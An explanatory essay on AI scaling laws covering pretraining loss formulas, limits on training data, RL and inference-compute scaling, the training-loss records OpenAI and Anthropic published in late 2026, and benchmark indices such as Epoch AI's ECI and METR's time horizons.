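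The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the rule of 20 tokens per weight has held up in later work and under sizeable disturbances to the data. The textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is more cautious about scaling laws in general. It calls them local empirical models because the slope can differ between experimental settings. Hoffmann's team saw a slight curve in their results where a pure power law would give a straight line.

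### Why a small fall in loss can matter a lot

The loss is an average per token, so even the small fall from 1.81 to 1.75, for a hundred times the computing power, compounds over the many tokens that useful work takes. When the loss falls by 0.06, the probability the model gives the correct next token rises on average by a factor of e^0.06, or about 1.06. Over 100 tokens, the probability of the whole passage rises by a factor of about 400. Small gains per step also compound in long tasks. An agent that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, finishes 37% of its tasks. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90%.

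The average loss also doesn't show which tokens the model got better at predicting. Models may have been nearly perfect at spelling and grammar for years, so a small drop in loss could come mostly from the few tokens that can only be predicted by working something out.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, measured the link between computing power and task scores directly. The team, at Apple, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion weights and tested them on twelve benchmarks. With the ratio of text to weights held constant, they found that

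$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where Q is the share of answers that are right, after a correction for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. C is the training computing power, and A and α are new constants, fitted separately for each benchmark. The left-hand side shrinks smoothly, but the score itself follows an S-shape. Suppose that every tenfold increase in computing power halves −log Q, and that a model starts at 1%. Its scores would then be 10%, 32%, 56%, 75% and 87%. The gains grow at first (9 points, then 22, then 25) and shrink afterwards (19, then 12), although nothing about the underlying law has changed. Someone who watched only the first few models would see progress speeding up, and someone who started with the last three would see it running out.

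The Apple team fitted their curves to smaller runs and used them to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times the computing power. The predictions were off by two percentage points on average, and by more than five on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

This seems to contradict Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), who found multiple-choice scores hard to predict in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They studied five families of models on twelve benchmarks, question by question. On one set of science questions, they measured the probability a model gave to the right answer out of everything it might have written. The logarithm of this probability was strongly correlated with computing power for about 90% of the questions. When they counted only the probability on the options offered, which is closer to how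 a multiple-choice test works, only 40% of the questions showed a correlation that strong. The link was weaker still for plain right-or-wrong scoring.

On a four-option question, a larger model may give the right option more probability than a smaller model did, but get the question wrong where the smaller model got it right, because one tempting wrong option gained even more. Loss on ordinary text doesn't measure how the model divides probability among the three wrong options.

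The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Schaeffer's team looked at single questions, where such swings are large, while the Apple team averaged over whole benchmarks and used one training recipe throughout. A developer who keeps the recipe fixed can forecast an average score fairly well, but forecasts for a particular skill or another company's model are much less reliable.

### How long the text will last

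The third model in the table needs 140 trillion tokens. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80% chance that models would be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. The research group behind the study, Epoch AI, had expected in a 2022 paper that models would be using all high-quality text by 2024. The group revised its estimate because other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than hand-picked collections such as books and papers, and that a model can usefully train on the same text more than once.

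The date when training text runs out depends partly on commercial decisions. Many developers train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per weight, because a small model is cheaper to run. Epoch projects that if they all used five times that ratio, the stock of text would last until 2027, and that at a hundred times the ratio it would have run out in 2025.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, still used the range of 2026 to 2032 for when the supply of training text would run out. Some leading researchers were already saying publicly that good text had run out. Shortages may come sooner for other languages than for English. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content and that the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028.

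Once the supply of text reaches its limit of 300 trillion tokens, a developer could still keep enlarging the model. The last term in the 2022 formula would then stay at about 0.04, so no model, however large, could get below a loss of about 1.73. Epoch calculated that enlarging the model alone could bring the equivalent of up to another hundredfold increase in computing power before progress levelled off. Each increase in model size would be expensive.

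Developers can also repeat the text. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) describes how researchers extended the 2022 formula to cover this, by replacing D with an "effective" amount of data that grows more slowly than the number of tokens the model reads. In the version that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted in 2023, it is

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

where U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of times the model rereads them and R* is a constant, which came out at about 15. Four passes through a collection are then worth about 3.7 collections of new text, and sixteen passes are worth about 10.5. No amount of rereading is worth more than 16. Epoch's figure of 300 trillion already includes an allowance for repetition, so nobody should multiply it by four again.

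Synthetic data, or text written by a model, is a less certain remedy. Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence that it can fully replace human text in pretraining. Some studies found that models deteriorate badly when synthetic text replaces real text, but later studies found that this doesn't happen if the real text stays in the mixture. Mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster, but the finished model is no better than one trained on real text. Synthetic text works better in the later training stages, where developers want examples of a particular skill. Models trained only on synthetic text have done well when they were small or had a narrow task such as writing code.

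Some synthetic text gets into training data whether developers want it or not, because new web content is no longer all written by people. Jassem (2026), in *Creeping AI*, reports research that found signs of AI generation in one in three new web pages. Stanford HAI cites a higher figure from the firm Graphite, just over half of newly published online content.

Epoch's estimate left out private data, which the researchers thought unlikely to be used at scale because it is scattered among competing companies and using it raises legal problems. That assumption now looks weaker. Amazon signed a deal in May 2025 to train on articles from *The New York Times*, and other firms have sought private sources too. *A Stargate for Data*, by the blogger willdepue, estimates that AI developers already pay outside suppliers about $7 billion a year for data, and expects more than ten times as much by 2030.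 Material of this kind, such as recordings of experts at work, is scarce for a different reason than web text: someone has to produce it.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that shortages of data will slow AI progress but argues that they won't stop it. One reason is that better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less data as well as less computing power, so this kind of progress doesn't require ever larger datasets. The essay acknowledges that data quality is a harder problem. Developers now get good data by improving what people have written or by paying experts. Once models are better than the experts, Forethought says, these sources will no longer be good enough, and AI systems would have to make better data than any that exists. How they might do that is fairly clear in mathematics and programming, where a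 computer can check the answer, but much less clear for judging what makes a good essay.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the supply of text matters less because the model learns from its own attempts at tasks. The scarce inputs are tasks that can be scored reliably and the computing power to attempt them. Researchers usually measure progress by the share of unseen tasks the model gets right. That share can't exceed 100%, so any curve used to describe it needs a ceiling.

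Khatri, Madaan and colleagues made the most systematic study of such curves in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 hours of processor time on graphics chips. They fitted an S-shaped curve that can be written as

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{half}/C)^{s}}$$

where R is the success rate after an amount C of RL computing power, R₀ is the rate at the start and R_max is the ceiling. C_half is the computing power that brings the model halfway to the ceiling, and s sets how steep the climb is. Take a model that starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, and let s be 1. It reaches 40% at C_half, 56% with ten times as much computing power and 59.6% with a hundred times. The last tenfold increase buys almost nothing.

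The ceiling, however, depends on the training recipe. The researchers changed one training choice at a time and found that many common choices, such as the order of the tasks, mostly affected how fast a model approached its ceiling, while a few changed the ceiling itself. One recipe can therefore beat another in a short test but do worse in a long one, so small experiments can be misleading unless researchers fit the whole curve. The researchers then combined the better choices and correctly predicted the result of one run of 100,000 hours from its first half. That prediction covered only a doubling of computing power, far less than the two-hundredfold jump from Hoffmann's experiments to Chinchilla.

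Patel's case for slow progress used Toby Ord's argument about how much computing power RL takes to improve a model. In pretraining, a 10,000-token passage gives the model 10,000 chances to correct its predictions, while in the simplest kind of RL, an attempt of the same length gets one pass-or-fail score. Ord also compared two charts that OpenAI had published for its first reasoning model, o1, one for more RL training and one for longer reasoning. On his reading, a gain that took 100 times as much reasoning would have taken 10,000 times as much RL training.

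That comparison rests on one early model and one mathematics competition, and the 2025 study shows why it is risky to generalise from it. If better training recipes can reach the same performance with less compute, or raise the maximum performance RL can reach, then the amount of compute RL needed on o1 is specific to o1's recipe. Ord's point about feedback is stronger because it applies to any method that gives a single score at the end of a long task.

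Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* how much the later training stages can add, though they don't separate RL from the other stages. They collected results for about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. For each level of pretraining computing power, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of finished models exceeded. This score also followed an S-shaped curve. They fitted the curve to the models of one period and checked whether it still held for the next.

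The curve held to within two percentage points on four of the six benchmarks, so newer finishing methods got little more out of the same pretraining. In mathematics, however, the best attainable score kept rising from one period to the next. Models straight out of pretraining were already close to the curve on a test of knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and following instructions. The later training stages evidently help a lot with tasks that require reasoning or particular behavior, but little with knowing facts. Most of these models were open ones that anyone can download, so the leading labs may be able to score well above the curves.

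### Reasoning time, and who pays for it

Gains from inference compute, the computing power a model uses while answering, also look steady on a logarithmic scale. On OpenAI's chart for o1, a hundredfold increase raised the model's score on the competition problems from roughly 20% to 80%, or about 30 points for each tenfold increase. That range was the steep middle of the curve, and a model already at 80% can gain at most 20 more points, however long it reasons.

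A user can also use more computing power by having the model attempt a task several times. The Krajewski team studied this with programming tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one of k attempts passed the tests. For a given model, −log Q fell as a power law in k, where Q is the share of tasks solved. If ten times as many attempts halve −log Q, a model that solves 30% of tasks on the first try would solve 55% with ten tries, 74% with a hundred and 86% with a thousand. The slope was steeper for models with more training, so a better-trained model gains more from each extra attempt.

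The scoring rule gives credit if any attempt succeeds. Success by that measure helps a programmer whose tests will pick out the working version, but not someone with a hundred draft letters and no quick way to tell which is best.

A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all later users, while longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that each token takes roughly six operations per weight in training and two when the model is in use. A model must therefore process three times as many tokens in use as it did in pretraining before the two have taken equal computing power. For Chinchilla, that would be 4.2 trillion tokens, or 4.2 billion answers at 1,000 tokens each. If longer reasoning raised the length to 10,000 tokens, it would be 420 million answers. These figures leave out the extra work of keeping track of a long context,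 so they somewhat understate the computing power that long reasoning uses.

Customers pay for longer reasoning when they are charged per token, whereas under a flat subscription the developer pays and so has a reason to keep the reasoning short. A mathematician with one hard problem may gladly pay for a hundred times as much reasoning, but a firm that uses a model to send thousands of invoices a month would pay the extra on every invoice.

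Developers can shift some of this computing back into training by training a smaller model on more text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the small version of Meta's Llama 3 has 8 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per weight. Its training took about a fifth more computing power than Chinchilla's. The 2022 formula predicts a loss of 1.95 for a model like Llama and 1.94 for one like Chinchilla, while the corrected constants give 2.02 and 1.97. The two models' actual losses aren't comparable because they used different text, but the predictions show why developers like this approach. The smaller model's predicted loss is only slightly worse, and it needs about a ninth as much computing power per token to run. However, its training uses more than ten times as much text.

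### When the method changes

In all these experiments, the researchers hold the method fixed and vary the amount of data, computing power or reasoning time. This makes the curves easy to interpret, but it also means we can't use them to predict what a better method would do.

An old forecast from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, shows that extrapolating from training budgets can badly mislead. Raising the budget from $10 million to $100 million had lifted the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. Extending that curve, CSET forecast about 80% for $1 billion and 90% for $1 trillion. By the time it published these forecasts, the best result already exceeded both, because people had found better ways to use existing models.

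Training on far more data can also bring little improvement if the training methods are behind. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked the other labs' improvements in training methods. Stanford HAI gives Olmo 3.1 Think as an example of a small model that performs well. It has about 32 billion weights, against 3 trillion for Grok 4, and the report calls the two comparable on several benchmarks. That is generous, since the report's own chart for one mathematics competition has an Olmo 3 model at 78% and Grok 4 at 93%, but the gap is small given that the Olmo model is about a ninetieth of the size.

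Chinchilla was an improvement in method because it used the same computing power as Gopher but divided it better between model size and training data. The gains from better text that Patel and Han measured would also show up as a move to a lower scaling curve.

Hoffmann's team wrote that future training methods should aim to raise the exponents in their formula. Even a small increase would help a lot. If β rose from 0.28 to 0.30 and nothing else changed, a model of Chinchilla's size would have a loss of 1.87 instead of 1.94. Reaching a loss of 1.87 with the old exponent would take about nine times the computing power.

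## Training-loss records published by OpenAI and Anthropic

Outsiders can run scaling experiments only on fairly small models, so they can't see whether loss in the largest commercial runs still follows the scaling laws. In November 2024, several news organisations reported that new models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had disappointed their developers. The reports generally left open whether the models' loss was higher than forecast, or had fallen as forecast without making the finished models much more useful, and the labs kept their loss figures secret. The reports often mentioned scaling laws, and some readers concluded, without this information, that the laws had stopped working.

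The belief in a slowdown lasted more than a year. In January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) said that growing evidence suggested pretraining "may be hitting a wall", and that the big companies were turning to longer reasoning instead. That December, Kahn (2025), the AI editor of Fortune, reported that Google's progress in pretraining had surprised people who thought the companies had largely exhausted its gains. OpenAI and Anthropic published their training-loss records two years after the first reports of a slowdown.

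### OpenAI's record

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures on 22 November 2026 to support a proposal that labs agree on limits to how far their models advance, using loss as one of the measures. The figures cover 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured each model's loss on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Losses then stayed nearly flat. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being released almost three years apart. Losses began falling again with GPT-5.3. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account that lists values from both labs' charts, gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2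 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released as of November.

If these are averages per token, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 47%. Over a 100-token piece of code, GPT-6.2 Astra would then give the correct text about three million times the probability that GPT-4 would.

The 2024 reports therefore had a real basis, at least at OpenAI, where pretraining made little progress for most of three years. The one clear exception is GPT-4.5, the model at the centre of those reports, which OpenAI called Orion internally and released in February 2025. Its loss was 0.876, against 0.904 for GPT-4o, so the bigger training run improved prediction. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5.

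None of this tests a scaling law directly, because OpenAI plotted loss against date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the record as proof that pretraining is still improving, but would like to see the same chart with training operations on the horizontal axis. Without those figures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-4.5 fell short of its forecast, or whether the steep fall in loss in 2026 came from far more computing power or from better use of it.

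### The break in February 2026

Two days after OpenAI published, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, put numbers on the change of pace. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines that meet at a break point, which can be written as

$$L(t)=\begin{cases} L_b + 0.022\,(t_b - t) & \text{before the break}\\ L_b - 0.156\,(t-t_b) & \text{after it}\end{cases}$$

where t is the date in years, t_b is the date of the break and L_b is the loss at that date. The best fit put the break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before it and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's internal model out of the fit.

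The factor of seven is less certain than the break itself. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR gives a range of about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The earlier slope is small, so a slight change in it changes the ratio a lot. That slope also averages a drop of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with the years of almost no change that followed. The later slope covers only about nine months.

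One doubt about the measurement concerns the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz passes on a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If GPT-4's total error on a stretch of code is 910 over 1,000 tokens, its loss is 0.91. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 900 longer tokens, a model that predicts the code exactly as well has a loss of 1.01. An uncorrected switch could have hidden progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had switched again, to a tokenizer that produces shorter tokens.

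Toby Ord worries that the whole shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes it is possible, since OpenAI says the sample is small. The sample also contains only code. Raschka suggests that some pretraining gains may come from tuning the share of code in the training data. A model trained on more code would do better on OpenAI's sample even if it predicted other text, such as history books, no better. The mathematical and scientific results of 2026 make it unlikely that the improvement is confined to code, but the record can't show how far it extends.

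### Anthropic's record

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with the company's own loss curve. The table gives the values that 机器之心 lists, along with any scores it reports for the models on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table dates Fable 5.2 to 9 November, when Anthropic released it with the announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, although 机器之心 places the launch in September.

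| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
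| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two labs' loss figures aren't on the same scale. Claude 1, a chatbot from early 2023, has less than half the loss of GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026, but this doesn't mean it is better at predicting text. Each lab tests its models on its own code and, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), reports loss in its own units. For the same model, the average loss per character is several times lower than the average per token. Repetitive code also has a lower unavoidable loss than code in which every line does something new. Oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, says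 that only the slopes can be compared. Even those are in different units, so the useful comparison is whether and when each lab's line gets steeper.

Anthropic's training loss was the same for three models in a row from June 2024 to February 2025, a period that includes the month when the slowdown stories appeared. This is perhaps because the models shared one pretrained model and differed only in later training. By April 2026 the loss had dropped by 0.029.

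Whether the fall has sped up since depends on which models are included. Loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 0.024 a year from then until the release of Fable 5.2 in November 2026, only a third faster. If the first period ends at Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, before the flat months, its rate is 0.027 a year and the speed-up disappears. The internal models' loss fell faster, by 0.013 between August and November 2026, or about 0.05 a year, though that rate is based on three models over three months.

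METR interprets the records similarly. According to Techkoll, it added to its earlier analysis that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. METR suggested that this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's was already falling.

### What loss leaves out

GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, and the gap in ability between them came largely from RL. Adding two more OpenAI models to the comparison shows that a model with lower loss can even be weaker. The scores here are also AECI scores, as reported by 机器之心.

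| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Kaplan uses this comparison to argue against a limit based on loss alone. For instance, a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

Reasoning explains most of the difference. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to work through a problem at length before answering, but in a loss test a model has to predict each token immediately. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says this kind of reasoning doesn't lower a model's loss.

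The recent Claude models also show only a loose relationship between training loss and AECI. AECI rose by 4.7 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 while loss fell by only 0.002, and by 4.8 points from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 while loss fell by 0.011. The internal model from August had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2 but scored 3.6 points lower. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that a lab's products have stopped improving, and the people who inferred a general slowdown from the pretraining problems of 2024 made roughly that mistake.

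A falling loss also doesn't indicate which new abilities will appear. OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and it expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

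Small differences in loss deserve extra caution. Kaplan says a developer can change the measured loss by altering how the learning rate declines at the end of training, or by letting the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. Neither necessarily makes the finished model worse. He describes these as ways to evade a limit, but the same choices could also shift the loss by accident. He still considers loss an excellent research tool, because a lab can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. That is reasonable within one lab, where the data and methods are known, but an outsider who sees only the final numbers can't make the same forecast.

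### Less computing power than people assumed

On the day Kaplan's article appeared, his colleague Sam McCandlish said that people tend to overestimate how much computing power Anthropic uses to train a model. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, and many took far fewer. A figure of 10²⁶ operations is about 170 times what DeepMind used to train its 2022 model Chinchilla, and less than twice what the 2022 scaling formula requires for a model with 700 billion weights.

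According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes most of the growth in ability over the past few years to better algorithms. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research. He adds that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since labs need huge amounts for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

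The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe what a developer gets from enlarging one training run. If Kaplan is right, much of the recent gain came from experiments that found better ways to use a run of modest size. Those experiments also used a lot of compute, which then counts as input in the argument about diminishing returns. No public curve relates that compute to the fall in loss, so returns to research could be diminishing too without it being visible in the labs' records.

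This seems to weaken Patel's expectation that progress will slow around 2030, when training runs can no longer grow fourfold a year. A lab that needs fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train a leading model can still scale up its training runs before it reaches the physical limits he had in mind. Shortages of chips and electricity could still slow the experiments.

McCandlish gave an upper limit for most models, not individual figures. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and a successor trained with 9 × 10²⁵ would both fit his description, although the second used more than four times as much computation. Part of the fall in Anthropic's loss during 2026 may therefore have come from larger runs. Anthropic can also use the disclosure to argue for a lower threshold in AI safety laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the company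 has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

### Explanations for the faster fall

Whether the new pace will last depends on its cause. If the loss of OpenAI's released models kept falling by 0.156 a year, it would go from 0.761 to 0.70 in about five months. At the earlier rate, the same drop would take nearly three years.

Better algorithms are part of almost any explanation. Kaplan credits them with most of the growth in ability generally, and the limit on computing power is consistent with that. But algorithms have improved throughout the history of language models, so they explain a sudden break only if something made the improvements come faster or all at once.

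AI may itself be speeding up improvements in models, by writing code and running experiments for researchers. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), whose evaluators had access to internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, and they say that much of what they saw had several plausible interpretations. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the findings at face value and concludes that AI already speeds up research much more than he had realised. He is less sure whether the cause is better coding help or better performance on the research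 itself.

The timing makes it hard to attribute OpenAI's February break to agents. Research for a model released early in 2026 must have happened largely in 2024 and 2025, when agents were much less capable. Pachocki's own forecast is also for a later date. Lorica reports that he thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, made with AI's help, could come as early as 2027.

The blogger nostalgebraist doubts the evidence from Anthropic for a different reason. In nostalgebraist's account, the faster rise in ability scores from 2024 came from OpenAI's models alone, and Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistance for the first speed-up, because agents weren't good enough then. The second may be the result of large-scale RL for reasoning, which Anthropic began using a year later. This is a plausible explanation of the ability scores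 but not of the loss records, because RL doesn't change pretraining loss.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more mundane explanation for OpenAI's break. According to gw, it is common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Meanwhile, the company had acquired far more computing power than its pretraining had been able to use. Once it solved its problems, it could apply the accumulated research and run several larger trainings in quick succession. Outside estimates are that a lab's largest runs take three to four months each, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 were long enough for this. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but treats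 it as the default hypothesis, which any alternative must improve on, and thinks METR should have included it.

The numbers fit this account fairly well. Averaged over the period from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.04 a year, roughly twice METR's rate before the break and a quarter of the rate after it. Much of the contrast therefore comes from the long flat stretch. Anthropic's loss had fallen further in the years before 2026, and its record shows a much milder break. If a general advance in algorithms or AI research had been the main cause, the two labs' records should look more alike. Google's success with pretraining in late 2025 also suggests the stall was a problem at particular companies rather than a limit of the method.

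Recovery at OpenAI can't explain why the loss of Anthropic's internal models fell so quickly between August and November. AI help with research is a better explanation, though larger training runs might have had the same effect. Catching up probably accounts for most of the break in OpenAI's trend, and real acceleration for some of it. The next few models should show how much is acceleration. If gw is right, OpenAI's loss will soon fall more slowly again, but if AI is speeding up the research, the loss should keep falling at the new rate or faster.

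### Why ability scores showed no matching break

OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster in 2026, but METR found no break at that point in ECI or in its own ability index, MCI. This is odd if loss even partly reflects intelligence. On 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR offered a possible explanation in a research note, which Techkoll describes. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

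They suggest that a model's score depends on two things that can improve separately: how well it predicts a single token, which loss measures, and how much it gains from writing many tokens, for example by reasoning at length, checking its work and trying again. ECI and MCI let models use any number of output tokens, so both kinds of progress raise the scores. The balance between the two has changed over time in OpenAI's models.

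Suppose a lab's score rises by 15 points in each of two years. In the first year, 13 points come from better use of long reasoning and 2 from better prediction. In the second, 5 come from reasoning and 10 from prediction. The score rises in a straight line, even though the slope of the loss curve changes sharply between the two years.

Earlier evidence fits the first half of this account. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four measures of ability began rising faster when reasoning models arrived in 2024. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time. The fourth measure, from a benchmark that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. Epoch AI suggests that labs hadn't aimed their recent RL training at such tasks, and notes that it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

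The second half of the hypothesis requires gains from long reasoning to have slowed just as gains from pretraining arrived. That would be a coincidence unless OpenAI moved people and computing power from one to the other. Lower loss on OpenAI's code may also matter less for general ability than the hypothesis assumes. In the METR researchers' favour, 机器之心 reports that OpenAI found models can complete more tasks without written reasoning as loss falls. Scoring the models from 2023 to 2026 with the same small allowance of output tokens would be a direct test. If the researchers are right, the scores should show a break in early 2026.

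## Benchmark records: how fast measured ability has grown

Two records of what finished models can do go back far enough to show a trend. They are Epoch AI's index, ECI, and METR's estimates of each model's time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. ECI gets around this with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. The basic formula is

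$$S_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where S is the score that model m should get on benchmark b. C is the model's ability, which is its ECI, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Epoch AI estimates these numbers together from all the results it has, along with the uncertainty in each.

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, models with an ECI of 130, 140, 150 and 160 would score 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Raising the ECI from 140 to 150 adds 38 percentage points to the score, but raising it from 150 to 160 adds only 10. On a harder benchmark, with a difficulty of 160 and the same slope, going from 150 to 160 would raise the score from 12% to 50%. Epoch AI publishes a fitted curve like this for each benchmark.

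The index can compare two models that never took the same test if other models took both tests. Epoch AI links 41 benchmarks this way and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. A single score makes sense only if models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Epoch AI checked this on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two tests rank the models in the same order. Between benchmarks from different categories, the median was still 0.68.

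Since April 2024 the best ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year. Scores for individual models are less certain. In figures that run to December 2025, Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 (range 152 to 158) and GPT-5.2 a score of 152 (range 149 to 157), so either could be the stronger model. The original GPT-4, from 2023, has a score of 126 (range 115 to 133), so the rise since then is far too large to be noise.

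The size of a point is partly a convention. Under the formula, ten more points on a given benchmark always multiply the odds of success by the same factor, but nobody can check independently whether going from 150 to 160 is as much progress as going from 120 to 130. In the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) also suspects that such indices are biased towards straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models and labs train models in response to the benchmarks. This is a good reason to distrust small changes in slope, but a weaker reason to doubt that ability is rising at all, since newer models also do better on unchanged older tests.

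### Measuring tasks in human working time

METR's unit is easier to interpret. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that one can write as

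$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where P is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are also new to the project. Someone who had worked on the same code for a year would finish sooner, so an agent would need a longer horizon to match two hours of that person's work.

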